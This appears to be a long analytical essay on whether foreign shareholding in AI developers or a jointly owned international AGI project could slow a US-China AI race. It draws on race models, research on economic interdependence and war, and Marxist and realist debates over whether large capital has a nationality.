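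Going from the first row to the last reduces each country's spending by 18.75, whatever the size of the security prize, *S*. That is a cut of 52 per cent when *S* is 60, but only 19 per cent when *S* is 300. If residents of each country owned half of both developers, the profits would cancel out, but each country would still spend *S*/4, which is 15 when *S* is 60 and 75 when *S* is 300.

The gap between winning and losing also determines enmity in the earlier race model. If a disaster is worth 0, moving from the first row to the last lowers enmity from 0.97 to 0.64 with the smaller security prize, but only from 0.99 to 0.89 with the larger one.

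More than half of the saving comes from home residents owning less of their own developer (the fall in *a*), an effect the second row shows by itself. Investors from third countries can therefore reduce a race between two states without giving either state a stake in the other, though they would have to own a great deal. Bostrom's illustrative cap of 20 per cent would rule out the last row.

Nobody can measure *S*, so the effect of foreign shareholding depends on how large each government believes *S* to be. An American victory is probably not much of a threat to a partner such as the United Arab Emirates, so shares might be a good substitute for an Emirati frontier model. For China, an American victory could be a serious threat, and an American official who believes that every month of the lead counts must also think that *S* is large. The same shareholding could therefore greatly weaken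 a partner's motive to race but hardly affect a rival's.

### Taxes and jobs

The example counts only shareholders' profits from a developer, but the host country taxes the company first. Bostrom accepts that by default most of the tax revenue goes to the country where the company is incorporated, and that this gives other countries a reason to prefer a different arrangement.

If the host takes 20 per cent of the profit in tax and shareholders divide the rest, moving from the first row to the last with *S* = 60 reduces spending from 37 to 22. This is a saving of 15, compared with 18.75 without the tax. Taxes therefore weaken the argument but do not refute it. Shareholders' own governments also tax dividends and capital gains, which would spread the revenue a little more widely.

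Jobs may give a government less reason to support its own AI developer than its own aircraft maker. Well-paid work stays in the host country whoever owns the shares, which is why Dick found that optimal subsidies were smallest where workers gained little from the industry. Bostrom expects AGI companies to employ few people relative to their value and thinks the public may blame them for destroying jobs elsewhere.

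### Investors and governments

A bigger weakness is in the third step, which assumes that a state loses less when its residents lose less. If a Chinese investor earns a billion dollars from an American company, the Chinese government gets only some of it in tax, and it may not give the investor's gain much weight when it makes security policy. A sovereign wealth fund comes closest to what the argument requires, since the state itself receives the profit.

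Bostrom argues that the financial interests of elites matter more than those of the treasury. Officials and business leaders with money in the rival's company would have personal reasons to prefer calm relations, and a visible, rising share price might reassure them more than a promise to share the benefits of AGI later. This depends on shareholders having some influence over security policy, and they probably have less in China under Communist Party rule than in the United States. Officials with large holdings in a rival's company might also look disloyal, which would give them a reason to sell the shares or to be especially tough on the rival in public.

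### Shares that the host can take away

Foreign shares weaken the motive to race only if their owners expect to keep them. Suppose that each country's residents own 40 per cent of the rival's developer but see an even chance that the rival will confiscate their shares if it wins. Their stake is then worth only as much to them as a secure 20 per cent stake, and each country gains more from winning because it might confiscate the other's shares. With *S* = 60, spending rises from 17.5 to 27.5, which undoes more than half of the saving.

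An even chance may be too optimistic when the states are hostile. Governments have blocked, frozen and unwound foreign investments in technology companies, and they have the most reason to do so when relations are bad and the company is about to become decisive. An investor from a rival country therefore risks losing the shares just when they would be worth the most.

Critics of Bostrom's proposal, as summarised by Algon (2025) in *Open Global Investment*, object that China limits foreign investment and tightly controls its companies, and that even the American government may be unable to make a promise that investors believe. According to Algon, Bostrom replies that weak property rights make the proposal less likely to be adopted but no less desirable if it were. He also points to the high demand for American financial products such as bonds, which suggests that investors still trust the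 United States to honour its financial commitments.

The first reply fairly defends the proposal but doesn't show whether shareholding restrains governments now. The second is weak when applied to rival states. Washington has a strong reason to pay its bondholders because it wants to keep borrowing from all over the world. It has much less reason to let Chinese investors keep a fifth of a company its military depends on.

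Bostrom's physical safeguards would be harder to break than a promise. If other countries could shut down American data centres, the American government would hesitate to seize their shares. But those countries could also use that power in a war or a trade dispute, so the government would be giving up part of the security advantage it is racing to gain. It would accept this only if it cared less about security than the argument's critics think it does.

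### Dividends without the technology

Foreign shareholders may not get access to a company's AI, even if their shares are safe from seizure. Bostrom expects that the host government may restrict sales of AI that could help another country's armed forces, and that this could lead China to continue its own projects. China might do so even if it owned much of the American developer and trusted the United States to respect property rights.

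When export controls shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, owning part of the company would not have restored access to the model. Voting shareholders might influence which products a company offers, as Bostrom suggests, but they can't override an export ban.

A state that owns shares in a rival's AI companies may still fear that it will be unable to buy their best models. It may then spend its dividends on chips and engineers for a domestic programme to become less dependent on that rival, in which case the shareholding would help fund the race rather than calm it.

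Bostrom suggests that states could add arms control agreements and non-aggression pacts if they wanted stronger assurances. Such agreements would address the security prize directly, since a state has less to fear from losing if it trusts the winner not to use AI against it. But most of the reassurance would then come from the agreements, which could have much the same effect without any foreign shareholding.

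### Rewarding the people who started the race

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the dangers of AI, has a different objection to the proposal. As Algon reports it, the proposal would reward the leaders and early investors of AI companies for increasing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. Opening a company to buyers worldwide tends to raise its share price, which benefits existing shareholders most.

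Bostrom replies that society doesn't currently tax people for increasing existential risk, and that it might be bad to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had. He thinks moral praise and blame are better tools for that purpose. Higher taxes would be compatible with the proposal as long as they didn't approach 100 per cent.

This answers the complaint about fairness better than the one about incentives. People who are now deciding whether to found or finance a developer can see how much earlier founders and investors made. A high tax announced in advance would not be retroactive and might deter some of them, which matters because more teams mean more danger in most versions of the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Bostrom's plan leaves room for such a tax, but it also includes a promise to investors that the government won't single out AGI companies for punitive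 taxes, so the tax would have to apply to very large fortunes in general.

Foreign investment can also speed up the race directly, because a developer that sells new shares can spend the proceeds on chips. The developer receives nothing when a fund buys existing shares from another investor. Bostrom's argument depends only on foreigners owning shares, so in principle all of their shares could be bought this way. But much of the Gulf money in American AI has come through funding rounds, which companies hold to raise money.

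### A jointly owned project

Even with foreign shareholders, one state would still control the technology. Several states could avoid this by owning and running a project together. The usual model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built a global satellite network. Member states invested in it, received a financial return, and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

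Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes in detail an "Intelsat for AGI", a plan that is still a work in progress. The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and votes. The other founding members would share 15 per cent. These are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Companies and other countries could buy 23 per cent, though only countries would vote. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had agreed to stop training frontier models.

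This condition is the main difference from Bostrom's proposal, which would let China buy a fifth of AGI Corp and keep racing. Under Forethought's proposal, countries that stopped racing would also get cheap access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Members would have some protection against an American takeover. Only half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, the project would encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use one. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, but the American majority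 could decide everything else.

These provisions address the security prize better than ordinary shares can, but mainly for America's partners. China would not be a founding member, so it would have no kill switch. It would also receive few of the free shares. Half of the 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population, so China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get just under 1 per cent of the project if every country qualified. It could buy more, but its reasons to stop racing would have to be mostly access to AI and trade, and belief in the promise about sovereignty.

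Bostrom thinks that China might be more willing to give up its own projects for an intergovernmental one than for an American company, and that other countries might also secure better tax treatment. But a treaty would take longer to negotiate, and governments would have to fund the project. The original Intelsat also did not prevent competition, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national or regional systems.

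## What research shows about economic ties and conflict between states

People who expect cross-border ties to calm the AI race are applying a much older argument, that states with economic ties are less likely to fight each other. Political scientists have tested that argument for decades, but almost always by studying wars and military threats.

### Angell and the war of 1914

The best-known argument that economic ties make war unprofitable came from the British journalist Norman Angell, a few years before the First World War. In *The Great Illusion*, he argued that a state could no longer use force to win the traditional spoils of territory, trade and tribute. He reasoned that modern wealth rested on credit, so a state that seized a rival's wealth would destroy the financial system its own economy relied on. Among Marxists, Lenin expected competition among capitalists to drive the great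 powers to war, but Karl Kautsky disagreed.

Angell claimed only that war would be futile, though many people remember his book as a prediction that war had become impossible. The First World War fits his claim quite well, since it impoverished winners and losers alike. But its outbreak counts against the hope that such costs will stop governments. Waltz notes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that Britain and Germany fought even though each was the other's second-best customer.

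Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, argue that the First World War is weak evidence against the idea that economic ties reduce conflict, because only part of Europe was closely integrated. In 1913 Britain, France, Germany and Russia belonged to a group whose members did an average of 10.3 per cent of their trade with each of the others. The average among the eastern powers was 5 per cent. Between 1871 and 1913 the integrated powers generally settled their crises peacefully, while crises in the east often led to war. The war of 1914 also began in the east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and alliances then drew in the other powers.

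This is a reasonable defence of the view that economic ties make war less likely. But the east differed in other ways too, since the Ottoman Empire was breaking up and its neighbours wanted the land. Gartzke and Lupu concede that they can't show that leaders held back to protect trade. Trade also didn't prevent war between Germany and Russia. Russia did 45 per cent of its trade with Germany in 1913, and Germany declared war on it the following August.

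### How ties might prevent war

Lost trade rarely adds much to the cost of a major war. This weakens the simplest explanation of how trade might prevent conflict, which is that war interrupts trade, so states that trade heavily have more to lose by fighting. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, finds that since the Second World War fewer than 4 per cent of pairs of states have traded enough for the loss to make a real difference. States also often keep trading with an enemy during a war.

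*Investing in the Peace* (Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, 2001) goes further, arguing that the cost of lost exchange generally shouldn't affect the risk of war. Suppose states A and B both want a prize of $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting costs A $20 and costs B anything from $0 to $40, but only B knows the exact figure. A makes one offer, which B can accept or answer with war.

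In their example, A offers B $30. War is worth $50 to B minus its costs, so B accepts if fighting would cost it at least $20 and otherwise fights. The chance of war is one half. Now suppose each state also earns $10 from trade during peace. B has more to lose from war, but A knows this and offers only $20. A thus captures B's $10 gain from trade, and the chance of war is still one half.

In this example, however, A could do better. Without trade, A's best offer is $40, which earns it an average of $52.50 instead of $50 and reduces the chance of war to a quarter. With trade, its best offer is again $40, but B always accepts, because peace is worth $50 to B, the most that war could be worth. A then earns $70 instead of $60. A would also lose its trade in a war, so it has a reason to demand less. At least with these numbers, the prospect of losing trade does prevent war.

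Gartzke and colleagues' own explanation is that economic ties let governments show their resolve without fighting. Any government can claim it is ready for war, so its rival learns little from the claim. But if it breaks off a profitable exchange, it accepts a loss that a bluffing government would be less willing to accept. The rival may then offer better terms. In 1911, when France and Germany were close to war over Morocco, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. Germany had a financial crisis by September and gave way in November. In 1956 the United States sold pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to international reserves until Britain stopped its attack on Egypt.

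Both episodes look at least as much like coercion as communication, since the financial pressure hurt the side that gave way. Political scientists now call such pressure weaponised interdependence. The British case shows that a state can use economic ties against a close ally.

Another argument is that international production reduces the gains from war. When companies divide production among several countries, an invader that captures one country gets only some of the stages and may lose access to the others. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, concludes that conquering the most advanced economies has become much less profitable. Gartzke adds that an occupier can't effectively force skilled workers to be creative.

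According to Dartmouth's *New Books Network Podcast* (2026), Brooks in his latest book examines sixteen ways economic factors affect war and terrorism, and finds that trade and globalised manufacturing sometimes promote peace and sometimes damage it.

### Dependence as a weakness

Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will protect them. A state that relies on foreign goods may lose access to them in a crisis, so Waltz expects states to avoid depending heavily on others if they can. He dislikes the word "interdependence" because it suggests that both sides depend on each other about equally. If one side depends more, the other has power over it.

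Waltz thinks close economic ties are more an effect of peace than a cause of it, because goods and capital flow freely where people already expect peace to last. He notes that the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia fell apart even though their economies were more tightly integrated than those of separate states. These examples show that shared economic interests can be too weak to hold a country together, but they are less informative about whether such interests make separate states more cautious.

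Realists such as Joseph Grieco also stress relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival. If an exchange earns one state $10 billion and its rival $15 billion, both are richer. The first state may still refuse because it fears the rival will turn the extra $5 billion into military power. This fear is strongest when only two states matter. With several competitors, a state that refuses to trade with one of them falls behind those that do. The race for first place in frontier AI is close to a two-state contest.

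### Why expectations matter

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that whether trade calms or alarms states depends mainly on how much trade their leaders expect in future. Replying to three reviews of the book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), he gives the example of a state whose economy grows from 100 units to 110 through trade. The economy also reorganises itself around imports, so if a partner later cuts off trade, output falls to 85. The state's dependence is the full 25-unit gap between 110 and 85. This gap gives the state a reason for peace if it expects trade to continue, but a reason to act while it is still strong if it expects a cut-off.

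Copeland's main example is Japan in 1941. After the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japan tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed. It moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear President Roosevelt would not give in. Japan's leaders thought their economy might eventually recover from the embargo, but that by then the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union would have overtaken them in regional military power.

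Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of them. This figure deserves little weight. Benjamin Fordham, a reviewer, objects that every period in the sample ended in a crisis or war. The sample leaves out long periods of good relations, such as those between Britain and the United States after 1896, when growing trade may have helped keep the peace.

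Gartzke's more basic objection is that if both states can foresee that trade will strengthen one more than the other, the one that gains less still has a reason to dislike it, however secure the trade is. Copeland's theory therefore does not solve the problem of relative gains, but it does explain why the same amount of trade can have opposite effects, which neither present trade figures nor relative gains can explain alone.

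### What the statistics show

Gartzke and colleagues provide the most relevant figures because they measured investment as well as trade. From 1951 to 1985, they studied pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, counting each pair in each year as one observation. A militarised dispute, in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against the other, began in 622 of the 20,990 observations.

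They measured capital openness by counting how many of eight kinds of restriction on payments and foreign exchange each government imposed. They measured exposure to direct investment, such as foreign-owned factories, as a share of the economy. For both measures, they used the figure for the less open or less exposed state in each pair. The table shows their estimates for neighbours that are not allies.

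| Economic ties | Chance of a new dispute in a year | Compared with average ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1.05 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Both states belong to the same currency area | 0.54 per cent | 51 per cent |
| Direct investment and capital openness both one standard deviation higher | 0.28 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Same currency area, with investment, openness and trade all one standard deviation higher | 0.13 per cent | 12 per cent |

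These are large effects, but the estimates use only 2,133 observations, about a tenth of the sample, because investment data were missing for most pairs. In this smaller group, the effect of a shared currency area could easily be due to chance. The effect of direct investment remained when Gartzke and colleagues controlled for how similarly the two states voted at the United Nations. In several of the tests, however, disputes were more likely when the tie was unequal because one state had fixed its currency to the other's.

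Another limitation is that the measures record how open each state is to investment from the whole world, not whether the two states own parts of each other's companies, which is the kind of ownership at issue in AI. They also leave out portfolio investment, which includes most small shareholdings, because the data were too limited. The results are therefore only weak evidence that an Emirati stake in OpenAI or an American stake in Tencent makes either government less hostile.

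The results for trade are less consistent. Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied 14,341 observations from 1870 to 1938, including 270 militarised disputes and 14 wars, and found that trade made conflict more likely. Critics, including Gartzke and colleagues, suspect that the result comes from how she measured dependence. Researchers disagree about whether to compare trade between two states with their total trade or with the size of their economies. A country that trades very little may do half of that trade with one neighbour, so the first measure would rate it as highly dependent on that neighbour even though losing the trade would hardly hurt it.

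A bigger problem is that peaceful states also trade more. Companies avoid countries where they expect trouble, and governments discourage trade with enemies, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. Gartzke and Lupu describe a study by Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny, which found that conflict probably affects trade more than trade affects conflict. They also describe one by Ward, Siverson and Cao, which found no relationship between trade and conflict after accounting for geography and the connections between disputes.

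The best way around this problem is to study changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* uses data from 1962 to 2014, when air transport improved relative to shipping. This increased trade between some pairs of countries more than others, regardless of their political relations. The resulting growth in trade made conflict less likely and less intense. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, so trade probably reduces military conflict. The size of the effect is uncertain because earlier studies disagree.

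### From war to racing

None of these statistical studies measures how much states spend on technology or what dangers they tolerate to develop it faster. Each finding therefore applies to AI only if the mechanism behind it would also restrain a race to develop AI.

The risk of losing trade would only weakly restrain governments from racing to develop frontier AI. War usually interrupts trade, but a government can subsidise its AI companies, or leave them unregulated, while trade continues. It risks losing that trade only if a trading partner responds by cutting it off.

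Signalling may even make economic conflict more common. If governments can show resolve by cutting economic ties, they have less need for force but more reason to use sanctions and embargoes. Gartzke and colleagues cite research by Gartzke and Jo, which found that states with liberal political and economic systems had fewer militarised conflicts with each other but more non-military ones, a category that would include a technology race.

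Brooks's argument could also mean that a fall in the value of conquest reduces the risk of war but gives states more reason to race. If a state can't gain advanced technology by conquest, it must buy the technology or develop it at home, and a state that doesn't trust its suppliers will choose to develop it.

The realist arguments apply more directly to AI, because a state that expects to lose access to foreign chips can start building substitutes while it still imports them, long before it considers war. City Journal's *How Commerce Drives Foreign Policy* reports that Copeland has since applied his theory to America's rivalry with China. In that account, leaders take a harder line when they expect trade restrictions to weaken their country in the long run and fear that decline more than escalating hostility. A credible promise of continued access might therefore calm a race more than more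 trade would.

Economic ties may matter more for America's partners than for China. Gartzke suggests that trade can prevent states from becoming rivals in the first place. That might help explain why Japan and the Netherlands don't treat an American lead in AI as a military threat, though their security ties with the United States could explain it just as well. Trade has already failed to prevent rivalry between the United States and China, so it can at most limit that rivalry.

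### The Anglo-German naval race

Countries with closely connected economies can still engage in an arms race, as Britain and Germany did before 1914. Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to building a large battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and both countries then built ships of the new type. Britain ordered eight of them in 1909 because it feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding. The German acceleration turned out to be much smaller than Britain had feared.

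Britain and Germany continued to trade throughout their naval race, and dependence on trade gave both of them arguments for building ships. Germany's naval planners said the country needed a fleet to protect its growing sea trade, which the Royal Navy could cut off. Britain imported much of its food, so it regarded any challenge at sea as a threat to its survival. Each government was trying to protect its own imports, but its ships made the other country's imports less secure. This fits Waltz's view of dependence better than Angell's.

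Economic ties may affect war and arms races differently, as in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. If Gartzke and colleagues are right, financial ties helped to settle that crisis without fighting. But Germany had learned from the crisis that it was vulnerable, and its parliament responded the following spring by voting for three more battleships and a larger army.

The Anglo-German naval race slowed before the First World War, mainly because Germany couldn't afford to match Britain at sea while also preparing to fight France and Russia on land. Taxpayers paid for the battleships, so the navy competed with the army and other public spending for the same money. This limit is much weaker for American frontier AI, because private investors pay for most of it.

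## The dispute over whether large capital still has a nationality

Private investors pay for most American frontier AI, so it matters whether large investors take their own country's side. Marxists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1914 Karl Kautsky, a leading theorist of German social democracy, suggested that the capitalists of the great powers might stop fighting over the world and exploit it together, as companies do when they form a cartel. He called this "ultra-imperialism". Lenin replied that such a deal would reflect the powers' relative strength when they signed it. Because countries grow at different rates, he expected a power that later became stronger to demand a larger share, and the deal to end in another war.

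Japan's rise is evidence against Lenin. Its economy gained on the American one for decades, and some observers predicted a war between the two countries, as the political economist Sean Starrs recalls in a chapter of *State of Power 2025* (Alami, Anugrah and colleagues, 2025), but no war followed. However, the United States was also protecting Japan militarily, so the case may show only that uneven growth is less dangerous between allies. Kautsky's forecast has held up better between the United States and its partners than between the United States and China.

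### Owners without a country

Kautsky and Lenin assumed that capitalists belong to national groups. In *The Pitfalls of Substituting Realist for Marxist Analysis in International Relations*, Robinson (2022) argues that the largest owners no longer do. They form what he calls a transnational capitalist class, whose members produce in many countries and own parts of each other's companies. He thinks it misleading to speak of an American or a Chinese capitalist class, because the groups of investors competing for profits are multinational.

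Robinson was answering a critic, David Chen, who had called this view Kautskyan. He rejects the label because he expects conflict rather than peace. In his account, members of the transnational capitalist class compete fiercely with each other and with smaller local or national capitalists. They agree only on keeping the world economy open and suppressing challenges from below. He sees a "built-in war drive" in globalisation, and notes that international tension justifies military budgets from which companies profit.

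States remain important in this theory. Robinson traces the tension between the United States and China to two jobs every government has. It must attract mobile investors, which it does with low taxes, weak regulation and downward pressure on wages. It must also keep the consent of its people, whom the same policies make poorer and less secure. A government that can't do both may direct public anger at immigrants or a foreign enemy. Hostility to China in Washington and nationalism in Beijing then help keep order at home, even when they hurt investors. During Donald Trump's first term, for example, American multinationals hesitated to exchange board seats with Chinese companies they had invested in, for fear of political trouble.

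If this is right, cross-border ownership will do little to calm the AI race, because the hostility comes from governments worried about their own populations. The owners may already prefer open markets.

Robinson's evidence includes foreign direct investment, cross-border mergers and shareholdings, and he gives little weight to shared directors. His main figure for the United States and China is the $1.1 trillion of shares in Chinese companies that American investors held in 2020. That is less than 3 per cent of the $40.3 trillion that companies listed in the United States were worth in 2022, according to Starrs's chapter in Alami and colleagues. The figure also predates the Biden administration's restrictions on American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. In the other direction, Spectre's *A World Disjointed* (2025) reports that China held $1.8 trillion of American securities in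 2024, but about $1 trillion of this was government debt, which pays the same interest whichever companies succeed.

Robinson also cites Peter Phillips, who found that 17 financial companies managed $41.1 trillion in 2018, though much of that money belongs to clients, and that the companies were so interconnected that nobody could sort them by country. The historian Adam Tooze, in a conversation that Alami and colleagues print, describes something closer to two systems: a dollar system that American firms such as BlackRock dominate, and a separate Chinese system behind currency controls.

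Spectre raises the more basic objection that the theory can explain almost any policy. Opening markets can be explained as serving transnational investors, and closing them as giving in to nationalism. One way to test the theory is to check whether hostility rises after trouble at home, as it should if Robinson is right. It would be evidence against him if a popular government with a growing economy tightened its controls because its rival had built a better model.

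In an interview with Fuentes (2023), *What US-China tensions can tell us about the global political and economic orders*, he also said there was "no evidence" that transnational capitalists supported protectionism. He pointed out that the US Chamber of Commerce opposed tariffs and that executives such as Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook had visited China to discuss expanding there. This claim is easier to check, because it would be wrong if large multinationals lobbied for lasting trade barriers.

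### Companies that answer to a state

Chen (2021), in *Rethinking Globalization and the Transnational Capitalist Class*, sees the conflict as an imperialist rivalry and attributes it to "growing tension between different national capitals". Robinson, who quotes the phrase, objects that Chen never defines imperialist rivalry and that Chen's own data show Chinese companies becoming more entwined with foreign ones. Spectre accepts that the American and Chinese economies are far more connected than the British and German ones were before 1914, but mostly sides with Chen.

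The best evidence that large capital still has a nationality is the Communist Party's control over Chinese companies. All of China's 500 largest private companies have Party cells, and the Party chooses the top managers of state-owned companies. Managers run the daily business, but studies generally find that the Party leadership has the final say. The "Made in China 2025" plan also set targets for Chinese companies' share of markets at home and abroad, which would make little sense if a company's nationality didn't matter.

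Much of the disagreement arises because Robinson mostly counts profit rights, which cross borders, while Spectre looks at control, which mostly doesn't. Tencent fits both descriptions, but control matters more in the AI race.

The American evidence is less clear. Large American companies once pressed for closer trade with China, but Spectre reports that they increasingly support tougher policies, including tariffs, to make Beijing stop favouring its own firms. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, who once firmly opposed protectionism, said in January 2025 that tariffs could "bring people to the table". This doesn't quite refute Robinson, because executives who back tariffs in order to open the Chinese market still want an open market.

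Companies that moved production home and took American subsidies are better evidence that capital is becoming more national. Yet Alexander notes in *The AI arms race* that the US government also granted Taiwan's TSMC $6.6 billion towards a factory in Arizona. The government evidently cared more about the factory's location than its ownership.

Murdaco (2025), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Containment*, likewise argues that the American policy of containing China has economic roots, although officials justify it on security grounds. This explanation would be hard to defend if containment regularly cost America's largest companies more than it earned them. Chip export controls may be such a case, since Nvidia, one of the most valuable of them, lobbied successfully against one of the rules.

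### Where the profits go

Starrs agrees with Chen that large capital has a nationality, but thinks people overrate China because they look at gross domestic product (GDP). GDP measures what a country produces within its borders, whoever owns the factories. When a foreign company assembles an iPhone in China, the work adds to Chinese output but much of the profit goes to Apple. In *US Economic Decline Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an interview with Holbrook and McLaren (2025), Starrs therefore measures economic power by the position of large corporations.

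The choice of measure makes a large difference, as these figures from Starrs's chapter in Alami and colleagues show:

| Measure | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2021 | 15.5 per cent | 30.5 per cent |
| Share of world GDP, 2023 | 26 per cent | 16.9 per cent |
| Share of the value of the world's listed companies, 2022 | 43 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
| Sectors in which the country's companies lead, 2024 | 19 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

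Foreign-owned companies also accounted for about three-quarters of the goods that China made from imported materials and exported in 2022, a category that includes much of its electronics. Starrs and Wade, in *No end in sight for global capitalism*, argue that China's rise within world capitalism has helped to preserve American dominance. One reason is that China, even as the two countries compete, puts much of its export earnings into American government bonds and so helps to finance a government that is trying to contain it.

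Starrs first compiled figures on who owns the world's 500 largest corporations for a dissertation, *The Persistence of American Economic Power in Global Capitalism*. In the 2021 data, American investors owned 46 per cent of the shares in the top 500 listed companies. This is weaker evidence against a transnational class than it appears, because Alami and colleagues report that North Americans also own about 46 per cent of the world's private financial wealth. If investors everywhere held the same mix of shares regardless of nationality, Americans would still own roughly that much of the top companies.

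A better test is whether investors own much more of their own country's companies than of foreign ones. In frontier AI they probably do, since most known foreign stakes in American developers are small.

Even where ownership is national, it doesn't show what the owners want. Apple's American shareholders profit from factories in China and may lose money when relations between the United States and China get worse. Starrs's figures therefore show that Americans have a great deal to protect, but not that they would gain from a race.

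Starrs would be wrong about American dominance if Chinese companies came to lead in most sectors, or if they replaced foreign-owned factories as the makers of China's advanced exports. The second change has begun. Private Chinese companies made 20 per cent of China's exports assembled from imported materials in 2022, about twice their share when the trade war started in 2018.

### When platforms and states strengthen each other

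A company's nationality may depend less on its shareholders than on its dealings with a government. Rolf and Schindler develop this idea for digital platforms in *The US–China rivalry and the emergence of state platform capitalism*. These companies provide technology, such as app stores, payment systems and cloud services, that people and businesses use to deal with each other. A platform sets the rules for everyone who uses it, including people abroad, and most of the largest platforms are American or Chinese.

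In state platform capitalism, each government uses its country's platform companies to gain influence in places where it has no legal authority. In return, it gives them contracts, shields them from foreign regulators and helps them expand. In Kuala Lumpur, for example, Alibaba began with cloud computing and digital logistics, then extended its services to customs clearance and traffic management. Each new service makes it harder for the city to change supplier. American strategists worry about this dependence whether or not Beijing ever tries to exploit it.

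Governments need the companies too. Google spent about $45 billion on research and development in 2024, around five times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research. Beijing, Shanghai and other Chinese cities issue computing vouchers that cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of training AI, according to Timcke in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*.

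If this theory is right, foreign shareholding hardly matters, because a Scottish fund can own part of both Alibaba and Amazon without changing what either company does for its government. The theory also extends the AI race to third countries, because a cloud contract in Malaysia can strengthen a state as well as a company. Such competition doesn't have to divide the world into closed blocs. Spectre describes a study of Egypt, where Chinese infrastructure spending made the country more attractive to Western investors.

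Rolf and Schindler accept that companies and their home governments sometimes clash, but treat the clashes as secondary. Frequent and costly clashes would therefore count against their view, and some have been large. In 2020 the Chinese government cancelled the listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the country's banking policy. The listing would have been the largest in the world at the time. The American export controls that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 also cut off the company's customers.

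A defender of the theory could reply that governments discipline companies to make them more useful, but neither government was extending its platforms' reach in the Ant and Fable 5 cases. Starrs describes the Ant case as part of a crackdown on private finance in which Beijing put its own control ahead of expansion abroad. The Fable 5 shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to look for a supplier that Washington couldn't switch off.

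### AI as an arms race and as a symptom of decline

Alexander applies the idea of imperialist rivalry to AI, arguing that competition between companies has fused with competition between states, mainly because of the scale of AI development. American data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours of electricity a year until 2017 but 176 in 2023, an increase Alexander attributes to the rush to build larger models. Companies seek government help to obtain so much power and capital, while governments turn to them for military AI.

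Even in Alexander's account, the fusion of state and capital is incomplete. After Nvidia's success over the export rule, Alexander concedes that the American state "still has to negotiate with its own major capitalists". DeepSeek is also hard to fit into this account. In January 2025 it released a model that matched leading American ones on some tests after training on far fewer advanced chips, and Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value. Alexander treats this as a contest between two blocs of state and capital, but DeepSeek's early money came from its founder's hedge fund. If more developers reached the frontier without much state help, it would be hard to argue that the scale of AI forces companies and states together.

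Timcke thinks the investment boom has more to do with a shortage of profitable alternatives. Timcke draws on Giovanni Arrighi, who saw the same pattern in the periods of Dutch, British and American leadership. The leading power first invests in production and trade. When competitors catch up, profits from these activities fall and its investors turn to finance, which signals the "autumn" of its leadership. In the United States, finance's share of corporate profits rose from 10 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2006. AI combines features of both stages, because companies are building data centres while investors value the companies for profits they have yet to make.

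On this reading, investors would keep putting large sums into AI even without any rivalry with China. The race would slow when they lost patience, whatever governments agreed. Chinese competition might still help companies justify the spending, but it would not be the reason investors had so much money to invest.

By Timcke's figures, investors valued Anthropic at about $61 billion in 2025, when its annual revenue was $5 billion, and at $965 billion by the middle of 2026, when its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. Revenue had grown more than ninefold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies can't find enough paying customers. But the valuation had grown almost sixteenfold, so investors were paying more for each dollar of sales. Timcke also took the cool reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that models might be reaching a plateau, but models have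 improved greatly since then.

Starrs's data also show little sign of American decline. The US share of world GDP fell to 21 per cent in 2011 but recovered to 26 per cent by 2023, partly because the dollar strengthened. The best evidence against Timcke would be lasting profits at the AI developers and faster growth in the industries that use their models. A crash would not prove Timcke right, since the dot-com crash ruined many internet companies without ending American leadership of the internet.

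## The case that state rivalry drives the race

Realists can explain the race without saying much about investors. They start from the danger that governments see in one another, and they need four premises:

1. No authority stands above states, so each has to look after its own security.
2. Advanced AI could shift military and economic power from one state to another.
3. A state that falls behind may never catch up.
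4. No state can be sure what its rivals are building, or what they would do with a lead.

Each state must therefore push ahead, even if all would prefer a slower pace. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, whose response leaves both worse off.

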